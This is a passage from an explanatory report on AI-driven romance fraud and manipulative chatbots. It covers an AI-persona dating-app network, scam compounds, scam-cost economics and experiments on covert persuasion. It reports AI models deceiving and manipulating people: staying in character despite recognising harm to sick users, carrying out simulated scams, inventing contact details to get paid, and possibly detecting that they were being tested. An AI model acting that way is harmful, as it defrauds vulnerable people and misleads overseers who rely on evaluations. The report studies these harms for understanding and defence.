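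The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the same judging process produced the scores used to block answers and measured success. The manipulators also stated their aims fairly openly, whereas an agent already playing a persona chats without stating its aims. The approach has an advantage over an ordinary filter because it takes into account who is asking and what the answer would help them do.

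A fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer can leave out any such check. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested models in a simulated online environment and found that the safety features of the leading commercial models were effective against romance scams. Very small open models were not capable enough to run the scams independently, but medium-sized ones were, and their safeguards did not prevent the misuse.

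## A dating-app network run largely by AI personas

By April 2026, a company was running thousands of machine-written personas and charging the public to talk to them. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. Anthropic could examine the network because the personas ran on Claude. It labels the operator GTG-15001. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's term for anyone it finds abusing AI.

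The operator, an app studio in China, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and then to play most of the members. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, mostly in the United States. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages.

That is roughly 170,000 messages a day, or about 94 for each person over the two weeks. Someone sending one message a minute for an eight-hour shift would send 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to send that many by hand. The number per person probably varied widely, from users who left after a few messages to users who chatted for hours.

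The methods were already known. In 2025, Anthropic had found a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for human scammers to send. In this network, Claude replied to users directly and at a much larger scale.

### How the apps made money

Users swiped through profiles that included about three AI personas for every real person, with no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled with coins bought in the app. The studio therefore earned more the longer people kept talking, and didn't need a fake investment or an invented emergency. Ashley Madison's scripted bots had only prompted a man's first payment because they couldn't hold a conversation, whereas the Claude personas could keep one going while the studio charged for it throughout.

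Each persona moved through a fixed series of conversational stages, with instructions to hide that it was automated and deflect requests for photos or video calls. The rest of the software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and passed off a recording as live video when no real person was available. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic doesn't report what the studio did with that information, but one obvious use would be to have a human take over the chat.

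Claude could not take live video calls or follow users back on social media, so the studio recruited gig workers by invitation to do both and mixed their profiles in with the personas. The workers earned a fee for each message, call and follow. A user who saw a match laugh and answer questions on a live call could tell that this match was a real person. The call was good evidence that the app had real members, but it was no evidence that the user's next match was real.

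Even the gig workers hardly wrote anything. For each user they matched with, a small model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. The tapped reply took precedence over any that Claude was about to send automatically. A video call was the most sensible check available to a suspicious user, but it confirmed only the match's face, and the messages that followed could still have been written by a machine.

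### Why the chats looked harmless

Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Its instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, whose users know that the character is artificial. This network was deceptive because the studio advertised its members as human and charged people to talk to them, but neither fact was visible from inside a conversation.

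The content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested had missed romance-baiting for much the same reason. Their proposal to check whole conversations for a turn to investment would not have helped here, because these chats never mentioned investing. Even a complete record of a chat could have looked like one from a companion app.

Clearer evidence came from developers' documents, which described features that hid parts of the apps, including a route to outside payment processors, during Apple's and Google's reviews. The studio also reached Claude through resellers in China and a changing set of throwaway accounts, which an honest companion app would have less reason to do. Anthropic doesn't explain which clue came first, but it notes that its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts of this kind. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other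 AI companies whose models the studio used. It doesn't report whether the apps closed. Even without Claude, the studio would still have had its apps, users and gig workers, and could have looked for another model to write the messages.

In a small number of the sampled exchanges, Claude did identify the harm in its written reasoning, but it still answered as the character instead of refusing. In some of these, users had told the persona that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed a similar gap between what a model recognised and what it did.

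Anthropic has not published the replies, so it is unclear how bad they were. A character in an honest companion app could respond kindly to a sick user without misleading anyone. But these users were confiding in someone they believed was real, on an app that charged for messages.

### What remains unknown

Nobody outside the studio knows how much the users lost. Anthropic does not give the price of a coin, the share of the 25,000 who paid, or how long people stayed. The apps may have taken a few dollars from most users or thousands from a small number. Anthropic had access to the messages and some of the developers' documents but perhaps not to the payment records, which would explain why it describes the software in detail but not the losses.

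凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) notes that Anthropic also left out the users' age and sex, the studio's name, and whether anyone had gone to the police, and that no independent party had verified the findings. The number of users who suspected a bot is missing too, although the studio tracked them. That number would be rare evidence of how often people notice a machine when no researcher has told them to look for one.

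National statistics don't show how much money Americans lose to romance scams that use AI personas. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, FBI data show that losses to all romance scams rose 38% in 2025 to nearly $1 billion. The FTC's figure for the same year is $1.47 billion. Users who never discover that a match was a machine also have nothing to report.

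One case also cannot show how common such networks are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical of misuse.

### The same business with human operators

Companies have long charged lonely people by the message. In July 2026 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation of dating sites belonging to Social Discovery Group (SDG), a company founded in 1993 and based in Malta. The sites include AmoLatina and Dating.com. Some members pay for nearly everything they do on the sites, while others use them free.

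On AmoLatina, credits cost between 40 and 80 cents each. A minute of chat took one credit, so an hour cost between $24 and $48. An email took ten credits, and opening or sending a video took fifteen. Maria, a 51-year-old divorced mother in Cyprus, spent nearly two years writing to "Dan", who called her his soulmate and sent her videos in which he addressed her by name. She told ICIJ that she had spent $61,141 on him and two later suitors. All three profiles showed the faces of Brazilian models. Melanie, in Australia, reported spending $136,000 in seven months, which she recovered after suing. ICIJ went looking for victims, so these sums are not evidence of what a typical user loses.

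Several sources told ICIJ or other journalists that someone other than the person in the photographs was writing the messages. A Colombian model said a recruiter paid her about $83 for her first profile photos and that she never chatted with anyone. A man using the name Robert Wilson wrote to one victim that he had earned $400 a month overseeing chat operators who followed scripts. The Russian news outlet Verstka described a company in Georgia, Web Flex, whose operators worked in shifts around the clock and could choose from up to 300 profiles at a time.

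SDG denies employing models or chat operators, directly or indirectly, and says it bans profiles run by third parties or software. It says Wilson was an outside contractor who threatened a disinformation campaign after the company refused him inflated payments. SDG has suspended payments to the partner linked to Web Flex and hired an outside firm to investigate. A former user has sued in the United States, alleging that related sites are full of fake profiles. The case has gone to arbitration and is still pending.

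If the operators' accounts are right, much of what GTG-15001 did needed no language model. Paid messages, recorded videos, the use of other people's faces and writers paid per message were already in use. Even the proportion of fake profiles may not be unusual. The head of the Online Dating and Discovery Association, a trade group, told ICIJ he had seen data suggesting that as many as 70% of profiles on some sites may be fraudulent. In the Chinese studio's apps, 75% of profiles were AI personas.

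The older sites were also partly automated. Three Ukrainian software companies advertised tools that let an operator run many accounts at once and send prepared phrases. One offered an "autopilot" that sent out invitations while the operator was away. SDG said it had nothing to do with these products and prohibited them. Like the scripted bots of the 2000s, the tools still needed a person once someone replied with a question.

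A language model takes over that part of the work and avoids some of the mistakes people make when they handle many chats at once. Elizabeth, a retired instructor in New York, spent an estimated $50,000 over six years on "Enzo", who had a cat named Fernando. She then learned that he was also courting two of her friends and had told one of them the cat was called Coco. An agent that reads its persona's history before each reply is less likely to get such details wrong, although the agent in the week-long trial sometimes forgot a participant's name.

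Automation may also have changed what the remaining humans do. None of the women ICIJ interviewed had ever had a live video call on the sites, although AmoLatina's published policy required free members to join calls at least twice a month. The refusals eventually added to the women's doubts. When Maria complained, AmoLatina sent her another recording of Dan, this time on a bench. The Chinese studio, which was more automated, did offer live calls. With Claude writing most of the messages, it could pay people to appear on calls, the one kind of contact that users treat as proof that the other person is real.

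This comparison can't show that the machine-run apps earned more or deceived people more thoroughly. SDG does not publish its revenue or user numbers, ICIJ had no count of messages, and the two businesses differ in many ways besides automation. But both treated people who were ill in similar ways. Melanie had breast cancer while she was paying for messages from "Rodrigo". When she told him, he replied that his mother had had cancer and that he had spent a lot of time studying oncology. Whoever wrote that used her illness to bring her closer, so Claude's failure to drop the persona was no worse than what a person in the same role might do.

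A more lasting difference between the two businesses is how outsiders learned about them. ICIJ relied on victims, a disgruntled contractor and a model who found the work sad and quit. A business that replaces its writers with software has fewer people who might come forward out of shame or revenge. The company that supplies the AI model partly replaces them as a source because it can examine the messages, unless the operator runs an open model on its own computers.

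A new American law may also do little about an app like this. It requires dating apps to notify users if someone they have been talking to is banned for fraud, as Shiel (2026) reported in October in *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*. That should help on a site that wants to get rid of fraudsters, but the law depends on the app to identify and ban them, and a studio that creates the fake members itself is not going to do that.

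### How far scam compounds had automated

Romance-baiting compounds have far more workers that AI could replace. Alongside their trial, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, made up 115 of them, and the other 30 held more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The interviewers took notes instead of recording, to protect the interviewees.

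Insiders described a division of labour that suits automation. Junior workers send out "wrong number" texts and dating-site messages, then ask whoever replies about their job, family and investing experience. They drop people who seem poor or sceptical and chat with the rest for weeks or months, using scripts and playbooks. Once a victim trusts the persona, the worker must pass the conversation to senior staff, who introduce a fake investment platform, let the victim withdraw a small profit, and press for much larger deposits.

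In one scam division in Myanmar, about 260 of roughly 300 staff (87%) worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Former workers sketched the floor plans, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers. Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but they also identified more than 500 suspected compounds in the region, and others may divide the work differently. These jobs consist mostly of text conversation, but the figure does not show that a machine could do all of them equally well.

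All 34 people interviewed from late 2024, when the interviewers began asking about AI, said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A worker would paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT, ask for a reply or a translation, and copy the result back into the chat. This let someone who spoke only Chinese write fluently to victims in Arabic or Portuguese. At least three quarters of the 34 also reported using face-swapping software or similar tools for short "verification" calls.

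Fewer than 35% reported trials of anything closer to an agent, such as software that helped one worker answer several victims at once. Nobody described a machine handling the whole trust-building stage alone, and insiders attributed this mainly to cost. AI had made workers in these compounds more fluent and perhaps faster, but a person still read each message and decided what to send. The Chinese studio had removed that person from most conversations.

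Two OpenAI investigations provide more recent evidence. The first, reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), examined a fraud that targeted men in Indonesia and was very likely run from Cambodia. Social media advertisements for a fake dating agency led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where human operators and automated messages continued the flirtation. After building trust, the "receptionist" handed him over to a "mentor", a person who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. The mentor pressed him to complete "missions", each requiring a larger payment. Finally, the scammers invented fees to collect one last large sum, which they called the "kill".

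OpenAI estimated that this operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI could not verify the estimate, which depends on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. It also thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes the second investigation, which was prompted by a lead from WhatsApp and concerns a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The scammers ran romance, investment and gambling frauds, and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages and make images of forged passports and legal notices. Their messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people, and mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm these claims and does not know the total.

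The ring used the same ChatGPT accounts to manage staff. It recorded workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. It also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and visas. The ring had not replaced its chatters with AI agents, since it was still recruiting them and apparently stopping them from leaving.

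These sources probably understate the amount of automation. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so it would miss a ring that had moved its conversations to another company's model. Interviews with survivors would also miss any operation that had no workers. Still, it is fairly clear that many compounds depended on human chatters in 2025 and that at least one was hiring more in 2026.

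### Who asks for the money

In all the accounts that Gressel and colleagues collected, senior specialists took over to extract large sums. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of conversation. The specialist has to notice when a victim hesitates, answer objections on the spot, and keep the story consistent with the false profits on the fake platform. The Indonesian operation also used people at this stage. Victims dealt with a chatbot first, and human mentors later asked for the payments.

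The dating apps skipped this stage. Users made small payments as they went, which the app collected automatically, so no persona had to persuade anyone to transfer $50,000. If a clumsy message from Claude drove a user away, the studio lost some future coin sales, whereas a compound could lose everything it expected from a victim it had spent two months preparing. This difference in risk may explain, at least as well as any difference in technical skill, why a machine could run most of the dating apps' conversations while the compounds kept people in charge.

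Fraud bosses' reluctance to let an agent make the final request is weak evidence that an agent could not do it. Experiments so far have asked people for little more than signatures, small gifts and a harmless app, so the first good evidence is likely to come from a real fraud in which an agent has persuaded someone to hand over their savings.

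## What it costs to run a deceptive conversation

In one of the oldest email frauds, a stranger claims to need help getting a fortune out of Nigeria, then asks for a fee. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that the story's absurdity helps the scammer. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then spends hours corresponding with each person who replies. The absurd story puts off many people who would answer a believable one but become suspicious and drop out before paying, so the scammer spends his time on the unusually credulous.

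### A model of the scammer's profit

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, put this argument into a formula for the scammer's expected profit:

profit = N × (d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C)

- N is the number of people the scammer could pursue, here everyone who gets the first message.
- d is the share of them who would pay if he pursued them. Herley calls these people viable. A rich person who never sends money is not viable.
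- t is the share of viable people he does pursue, here those who answer.
- G is the net gain from each of them.
- f is the share of everyone else he also ends up pursuing.
- C is the cost of each conversation that leads nowhere.

The scammer wants a high response rate from viable targets and a low one from everyone else, but a message that more viable targets answer will usually draw more of the others too.

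These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose 100,000 people get a crude message, and one in 1,000 of them would pay $2,000. Half of those 100 viable targets answer, which brings in $100,000. Another 4,995 people, 5% of the rest, answer but never pay. If each of those wasted conversations costs $20, they cost $99,900 in total and the scammer makes $100. If each costs $0.30, they cost about $1,500 and the scammer makes about $98,500.

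The table extends the example to other first messages and adds a cost of $3, again with invented response rates.

| First message | Viable people who answer | Others who answer | Profit at $20 | Profit at $3 | Profit at $0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 30% | 0.5% | $50,000 | $58,500 | $59,900 |
| Crude | 50% | 5% | $100 | $85,000 | $98,500 |
| Plausible | 80% | 30% | −$439,400 | $70,100 | $151,000 |
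| Everyone answers | 100% | 100% | −$1,798,000 | −$99,700 | $170,000 |

When each conversation costs the scammer $20, he earns the most from the absurd message, even though it loses 70% of the people who would have paid. At $3, he earns the most from the crude message. At $0.30, he earns more with every improvement in the message and would ideally talk to everyone. A scammer who had to answer every reply himself could therefore lose money by sending a more convincing email, even if it raised his click rate.

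Herley also calculated that pursuing everybody is profitable when d is greater than C/(G + C). With $2,000 at stake, about one person in 100 must be viable if pursuing each person costs $20, but only one in 6,700 if it costs $0.30.

### Who becomes worth talking to

Many scams are so crude that sceptical people recognise them at the first line, and this has protected those people. If conversations cost little to run, scammers no longer have to write messages that sceptics recognise.

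Lower costs also make people with less money worth pursuing. If one person in 1,000 is a viable victim and the scammer talks to everyone, each victim has to yield nearly $20,000 when a conversation costs $20, but only $300 when it costs $0.30. Scam compounds have been choosy for this reason, and according to Gressel and colleagues, their workers dropped even people who replied infrequently. An AI agent could keep chatting with someone who answers twice a week.

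Lower conversation costs also make rare victims easier to reach. Herley calculated that when viable targets become ten times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall by a factor of 1,000, because there are fewer to find and he must also be far more selective. He can learn to recognise good targets only by finding many of them, which is hard when they are rare. A scammer who can afford thousands of failed conversations gets that experience as he goes.

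In Herley's model, each person is either viable or not from the outset. A conversation partner who answers doubts well may turn some sceptics into payers, which would raise d, the share of people who are viable, as well as lowering C, the cost per attack. The persuasion experiments suggest this effect could be real but modest.

Scammers have other costs besides labour. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online attacks, argues that an attacker's costs must include finding victims and turning access into money, and that cost is the main thing that limits attackers. It distinguishes scalable attacks, whose total cost hardly rises with the number of targets, from attacks whose cost rises in proportion to that number. The Nigerian scam is scalable only until people reply. An agent could make the correspondence scalable too, but the scammer would still need accounts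 to write from and a way to collect the money.

Those accounts can cost more than the model. According to Gressel and colleagues, scammers often set up dating and social media profiles with purchased identities at $70 to $100 each. If a platform banned each profile after 100 conversations, the profiles would add $0.70 to $1 to the cost of each conversation. More convincing messages also reach more sceptics, who can report the profile and get it banned sooner. In the example above, talking to everyone becomes unprofitable once a wasted conversation costs about $2, so a scammer with short-lived accounts might still have reason to be selective.

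### What agents have cost in tests

Running costs were already low in 2024. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, built telephone agents on GPT-4o that asked for passwords and security codes and used them on real websites. The researchers tried five scams five times each, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. A successful call cost between $0.12 and $2.51 in model fees. The most expensive scam was a bank transfer, which took 26 actions and about three minutes. A researcher played a credulous victim, so the test measured whether the agents could carry out the steps but not whether they could persuade someone.

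The cost figures also cover only successful calls. The bank transfer scam worked once in five attempts, so if a failed call cost about as much as a successful one, each success cost around $12.50 in total. Many of the failures in other scams came from transcription errors, such as a misheard password, which better speech recognition would reduce.

Two years later, *Cheap Date?* estimated the cost of running romance scams by text. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes the method. Francis, Bright and Gallacher gave 19 models ten attempts each in a simulated environment that linked a dating service, a social network and webmail. An attempt counted as complete when the agent emailed its target a bank transfer request with payment details. The system judged completion automatically, and human reviewers checked its judgments.

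Agents completed 21 of the 190 attempts (11%), and every success used an open-source model. Each model had at most ten attempts, so at least three models succeeded. Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, generally stopped earlier. Successful attempts cost about $0.20 on average, and the study also reports an average of about $0.30 per attempt. The researchers estimate that a capable open model would cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

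The researchers had programmed the simulated targets to comply, so the 21 completed attempts show that agents can get through the steps of a scam, but not how many real people would send money. The saving is also per conversation. If an agent cost a tenth as much per conversation as a human scammer but persuaded a tenth as many people, the cost per victim would be the same.

In Herley's model, C is the cost of talking to someone who never pays, but the test included no such conversations because every target complied. A real person might ask questions for three weeks and then disappear. Long chats can also cost more per message, because the model typically has to process the earlier conversation, or a summary of it, each time it replies. The true C for a romance scam is therefore probably above $0.30, though it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion in the example.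 Francis and colleagues list longer interactions, less compliant targets, account bans and mixed teams of people and AI as possible next tests.

Such costs build up less in a shorter fraud. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Megan Squire of the security firm F-Secure tested a scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models played the seller in 1,200 conversations. In each, the same model also played the buyer, with one of four levels of caution. The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn.

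Running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. The seller asked for $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery. If a scammer got just $35, one payer in about 2,300 conversations would cover the model fees, a rate too low for most people to spend their own time on the fraud.

Like the compliant targets in *Cheap Date?*, the payment rate is a weak guide to human behaviour, because Squire's instructions made every buyer want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery. The differences between buyers are more informative. Even buyers who disliked paying in advance did so in 92% of the conversations where the model cooperated, typically after the seller offered to split the fee. Buyers who wanted to know the seller's identity paid in only 21%. Some models overcame this by making up a name and telephone number. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave such buyers an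 invented number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16, but the simulated buyers could not ring the number to check it, as a human could.

### Why compounds said people were cheaper

Some compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost prevented full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a commercial model. That seems hard to reconcile with a saving of more than 90%, but the costs of coerced labour are unusual.

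Scam compounds take back much of what they spend on workers by charging them inflated prices for basic amenities, which keeps the workers in debt. One insider recalled a charge for "breathing seaside air". Each worker also handles many chats. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks.

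Suppose housing, feeding and guarding such a worker costs $30 per shift, another invented figure. With 100 chats per shift, each chat costs the compound $0.30 a day. A whole attempt in *Cheap Date?* also cost $0.30 on average, but those attempts did not involve weeks of contact. The worker could easily have been cheaper than a commercial model at 2024 prices.

How much an agent would save also depends on who is running the scam. The operators of a compound have already paid for buildings and guards, and possibly for protection by local officials, so replacing some of their workers would save only part of what those workers cost. A new group would have to pay for all of this before its first chat, so an agent would look much cheaper to it, as it presumably did to the app studio behind the dating fraud. Police raids would also make agents look cheaper by comparison to the operators of existing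 compounds.

The insiders were also talking about commercial models in 2024 and 2025, while the 90% saving is for open models in late 2026. Both claims could be right for their time, but the insiders gave only a general impression without figures, and the saving comes from a simulation.

Compounds can use workers and AI together. Koorimannil worked with software built on American companies' AI models. Records he smuggled out show him targeting some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. That is about 1,700 a day, so most of them can have received only an opening message or a short exchange. "Everyone is a robot there," he told Kinetz. Software that lets one worker handle more people lowers the cost of each conversation, but the compound still exploits the worker.

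### Why closed models stopped in the test but not in the field

No closed model in *Cheap Date?* reached the stage of requesting a transfer, but Claude, a closed model, wrote the messages for thousands of personas in the live dating-app fraud.

Most of the conflict probably comes from differences in the models' tasks. In the test, a single agent had to run the whole scam, including the request for money, which is the clearest evidence of fraud. The dating-app personas only had to chat, because the app took the money. A model can reliably refuse to ask a user for a bank transfer but still play a romantic partner who never asks for one.

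Squire's results support this explanation, because her scam looked like an ordinary sale. The instructions to the seller never described it as a scam, and she did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Her results also show that a closed model will not necessarily refuse to take part in a fraud. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused all 120 conversations, but the buyer paid OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro in 90 of 120, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 78 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 in 25.

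Recognising the scam did not always stop a model. Sonnet treated the exchange as a possible scam in its private reasoning or its messages in 105 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 65 of them. In one, it reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver. Squire observes that the models' reasoning tended to focus on whether they were being honest, when it would have been more useful to consider what the buyer could lose.

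Like Sonnet and GPT, Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in 88 of the 113 conversations it played, it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until delivery, which defeated the scam as surely as a refusal would have. Sonnet and GPT took the money far more often, yet a test that counted only refusals would have rated all three about the same.

Simulations may also make safeguards look stronger than they are. Squire found signs that the seller suspected the situation was staged in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, mostly in models that tended not to go through with the scam. Opus sometimes pointed to an obviously fictional email address. If closed models also recognised the simulated dating service in *Cheap Date?* as a test, some may have stopped for that reason. The study also used one setup for all models and did not try to get around refusals, whereas a real fraudster can keep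 changing his approach.

Even if a closed model always refused, fraud would cost little more as long as an open model could do the same job for a few tens of cents.

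## Chatbots with a hidden aim

A company that wants a chatbot to mislead users can openly present it as a machine and hide only its goal, such as collecting personal details or selling a poor product. The chatbot then doesn't need to write as slowly and briefly as a person. Its users may also be less wary than someone texting a stranger, because most people treat a chatbot as a tool for getting answers and don't wonder whether it has another purpose.

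### Asking for personal details

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much people would tell a chatbot whose operator wanted their data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four strategies:

- The benign chatbot just chatted.
- The direct chatbot kept asking for personal information.
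- The benefit chatbot answered the user's question first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also answered first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences, and assurances that it would not judge and would keep things confidential.

Participants believed the study was about what it is like to use a chatbot, and they could talk about anything. Afterwards they rated the chatbot and reported whether they had given false details. A program counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. The researchers also checked some participants' answers against the age, country and other facts those participants had given the recruitment site, and confirmed 40 cases of fake details.

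| Chatbot | Personal details obtained | Perceived privacy risk | Conversations with signs of discomfort | Confirmed fakers (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Very few | Lower | – | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 34% | 16 |
| Benefit | About as many as direct | Higher | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, more than benign | Lower | None reported | 4 |

Of the three chatbots that sought personal information, the reciprocal one obtained the least. It asked for such information about as often as the other two, so its sympathy did not get people to reveal more than blunt questions did. In the slides for their conference talk, Zhan and colleagues nevertheless call it the most effective of the three.

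The benign chatbot rarely asked for anything personal in 85% of its conversations, so the comparison with it mainly shows that people answer questions. A more useful baseline is a web form, tested separately, that invited people to enter personal details before the chat in return for a more personalised experience. On the form, 24% of people gave some personal details, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three inquisitive chatbots. A form is easy to skip, but people feel awkward leaving a question unanswered mid-conversation, even when a machine has asked it.

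The reciprocal chatbot matters most because users trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and found its questions about as relevant and justified. They were also about as unlikely to report giving it false details. People who met the direct or benefit chatbot more often noticed that it asked for too much, and many protected themselves by lying or staying vague. One wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another introduced himself as Josh and said the name was fictitious for safety reasons.

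A data collector may prefer a smaller number of true answers to a larger number of doubtful ones, and a user who feels at ease has no reason to leave or report the app. The experiment covered only one conversation per person, so it could not show whether the reciprocal chatbot would overtake the others after weeks of use. Because the researchers verified only a sample of answers, the direct chatbot may have obtained more true details in total.

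Participants mostly revealed less sensitive details. They shared their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health conditions and income less often. They knew they were in a research study, which may have reassured them. The largest model collected more information than the two smaller ones, partly because it asked several questions at a time. One of the smaller models tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges.

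### What reciprocity adds

People usually feel some obligation to return what they receive, including confidences. If a stranger on a train talks about her divorce, the listener is likely to share something personal too. Nass and Moon found that people do the same with computers. This exchange needs a conversation, because each side reveals a little more in response to what the other has just revealed.

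The reciprocal chatbot combined this exchange with several other things, so the experiment cannot show which of them put people at ease. Participants' comments suggest that the chatbot's own storytelling may have been the weakest part. Nobody complained about the supportive tone, but a few called the storytelling "inauthentic" or "unnecessary", and one asked why the chatbot needed the information when it was just an AI.

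Relevance may have mattered as much as warmth. One participant asked the benefit chatbot for advice about changing jobs, explained the problem, and expected questions about skills, but was asked about name and age. The reciprocal chatbot's questions followed from what the user had just said, so they seemed like part of the help. A person who sensibly checks whether such a question has a purpose will find one, because a good adviser would ask many of the same things.

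Here the user is mistaken about why the chatbot is asking questions. A promise of confidentiality is also false if the operator is collecting the answers. Expressions of sympathy are harder to call false because they contain no claim that anyone could check.

### Steering people towards a worse option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied advice instead of questions. They had 233 people imagine themselves in three situations, either financial (buying a fitness tracker, weight-loss pills or clothes) or emotional (low self-esteem, a critical employer or a conflict with a friend). Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. The harmful responses to an emotional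 problem were avoiding it, venting without reflecting, and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an adviser built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral adviser tried to help. A second had the hidden aim of moving the user towards one harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

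| Shifted to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, according to the abstract | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Financial, according to the results | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper gives two sets of financial figures. The set in the results is more likely to be right, because its figures add up to 100% when combined with those for the other outcomes, such as switching to the good option. In both sets, the hidden aim raised the rate by more than 20 percentage points. It also made people less likely to improve their choices. In the financial scenarios, people switched to the good option 32% of the time after talking to the neutral adviser, but only about 5% after talking to either of the others.

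Some participants also made harmful shifts with the neutral adviser, so without that comparison group, readers would have wrongly attributed the whole 60% to the hidden aim. Some people will change their minds for the worse in any long discussion of four plausible options, and Sabour and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in biases also contributed.

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, the hidden aim increased harmful shifts by almost the same amount in the financial scenarios (about 33 points) as in the emotional ones (about 30), if we subtract the neutral group's rate. The researchers conclude that people are easier to manipulate over money than over emotional problems, because harmful shifts were more common in the financial scenarios (49% against 32%), but those averages include the neutral group. The financial choices seem to have been harder to get right with any adviser.

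The paper's explanation of the difference also changed between versions. The first version said people facing emotional problems more often stuck with harmful choices. A later version gave the same percentages but said these people more often stuck with the good choice, and presented this as a sign that people trust their intuition about feelings. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, so the paper is poor evidence for either.

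### Why a list of tactics made no difference

One explanation is that the second adviser was already good at manipulation. It had participants' answers to a personality questionnaire, and it reasoned about their beliefs and weak points before each reply. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can flatter or hurry someone without a list of tactics, because that writing includes plenty of sales talk. The result therefore shows that the list added little to a model that could choose its own tactics, not that tactics are useless.

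The user's position also helps explain this. Participants had short descriptions of unbranded products and no reviews to look up, so the adviser was their main source of help. A confident recommendation with a plausible reason may therefore account for most of the adviser's influence. The experiments on political persuasion likewise found that several named techniques did worse than a plain instruction to persuade.

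Tactics can also make people suspicious of the adviser. The researchers did not ask participants whether they suspected an ulterior motive, but some mentioned one unprompted. In the financial scenarios, 29% of those who met the adviser with the list of tactics mentioned one, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim and none of those with the neutral adviser. This added suspicion may have cancelled out any extra influence the tactics had. Most people noticed nothing, though, and at least three quarters in every group found their adviser helpful.

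The groups were also small. Judging from the percentages, each financial group had about 38 people who made three choices each, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference between the two manipulative advisers. On the more detailed ratings, the list seemed to help somewhat in the financial scenarios and to hurt in the emotional ones.

### What hypothetical choices can show

The participants in this experiment chose pills for an imaginary shopper with a set budget. They didn't buy any themselves, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The researchers assigned the advisers at random, so the hidden aim very probably caused the gap between the groups. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change how people rank options, but not how many people would pay for the worse one.

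Experiments in which participants act for an imaginary customer could overestimate or underestimate how readily people follow bad advice. Participants may follow it more readily because the money isn't theirs. But someone who badly wants to lose weight may be more open to an argument for a miracle pill than a participant who has only read that the customer wants to.

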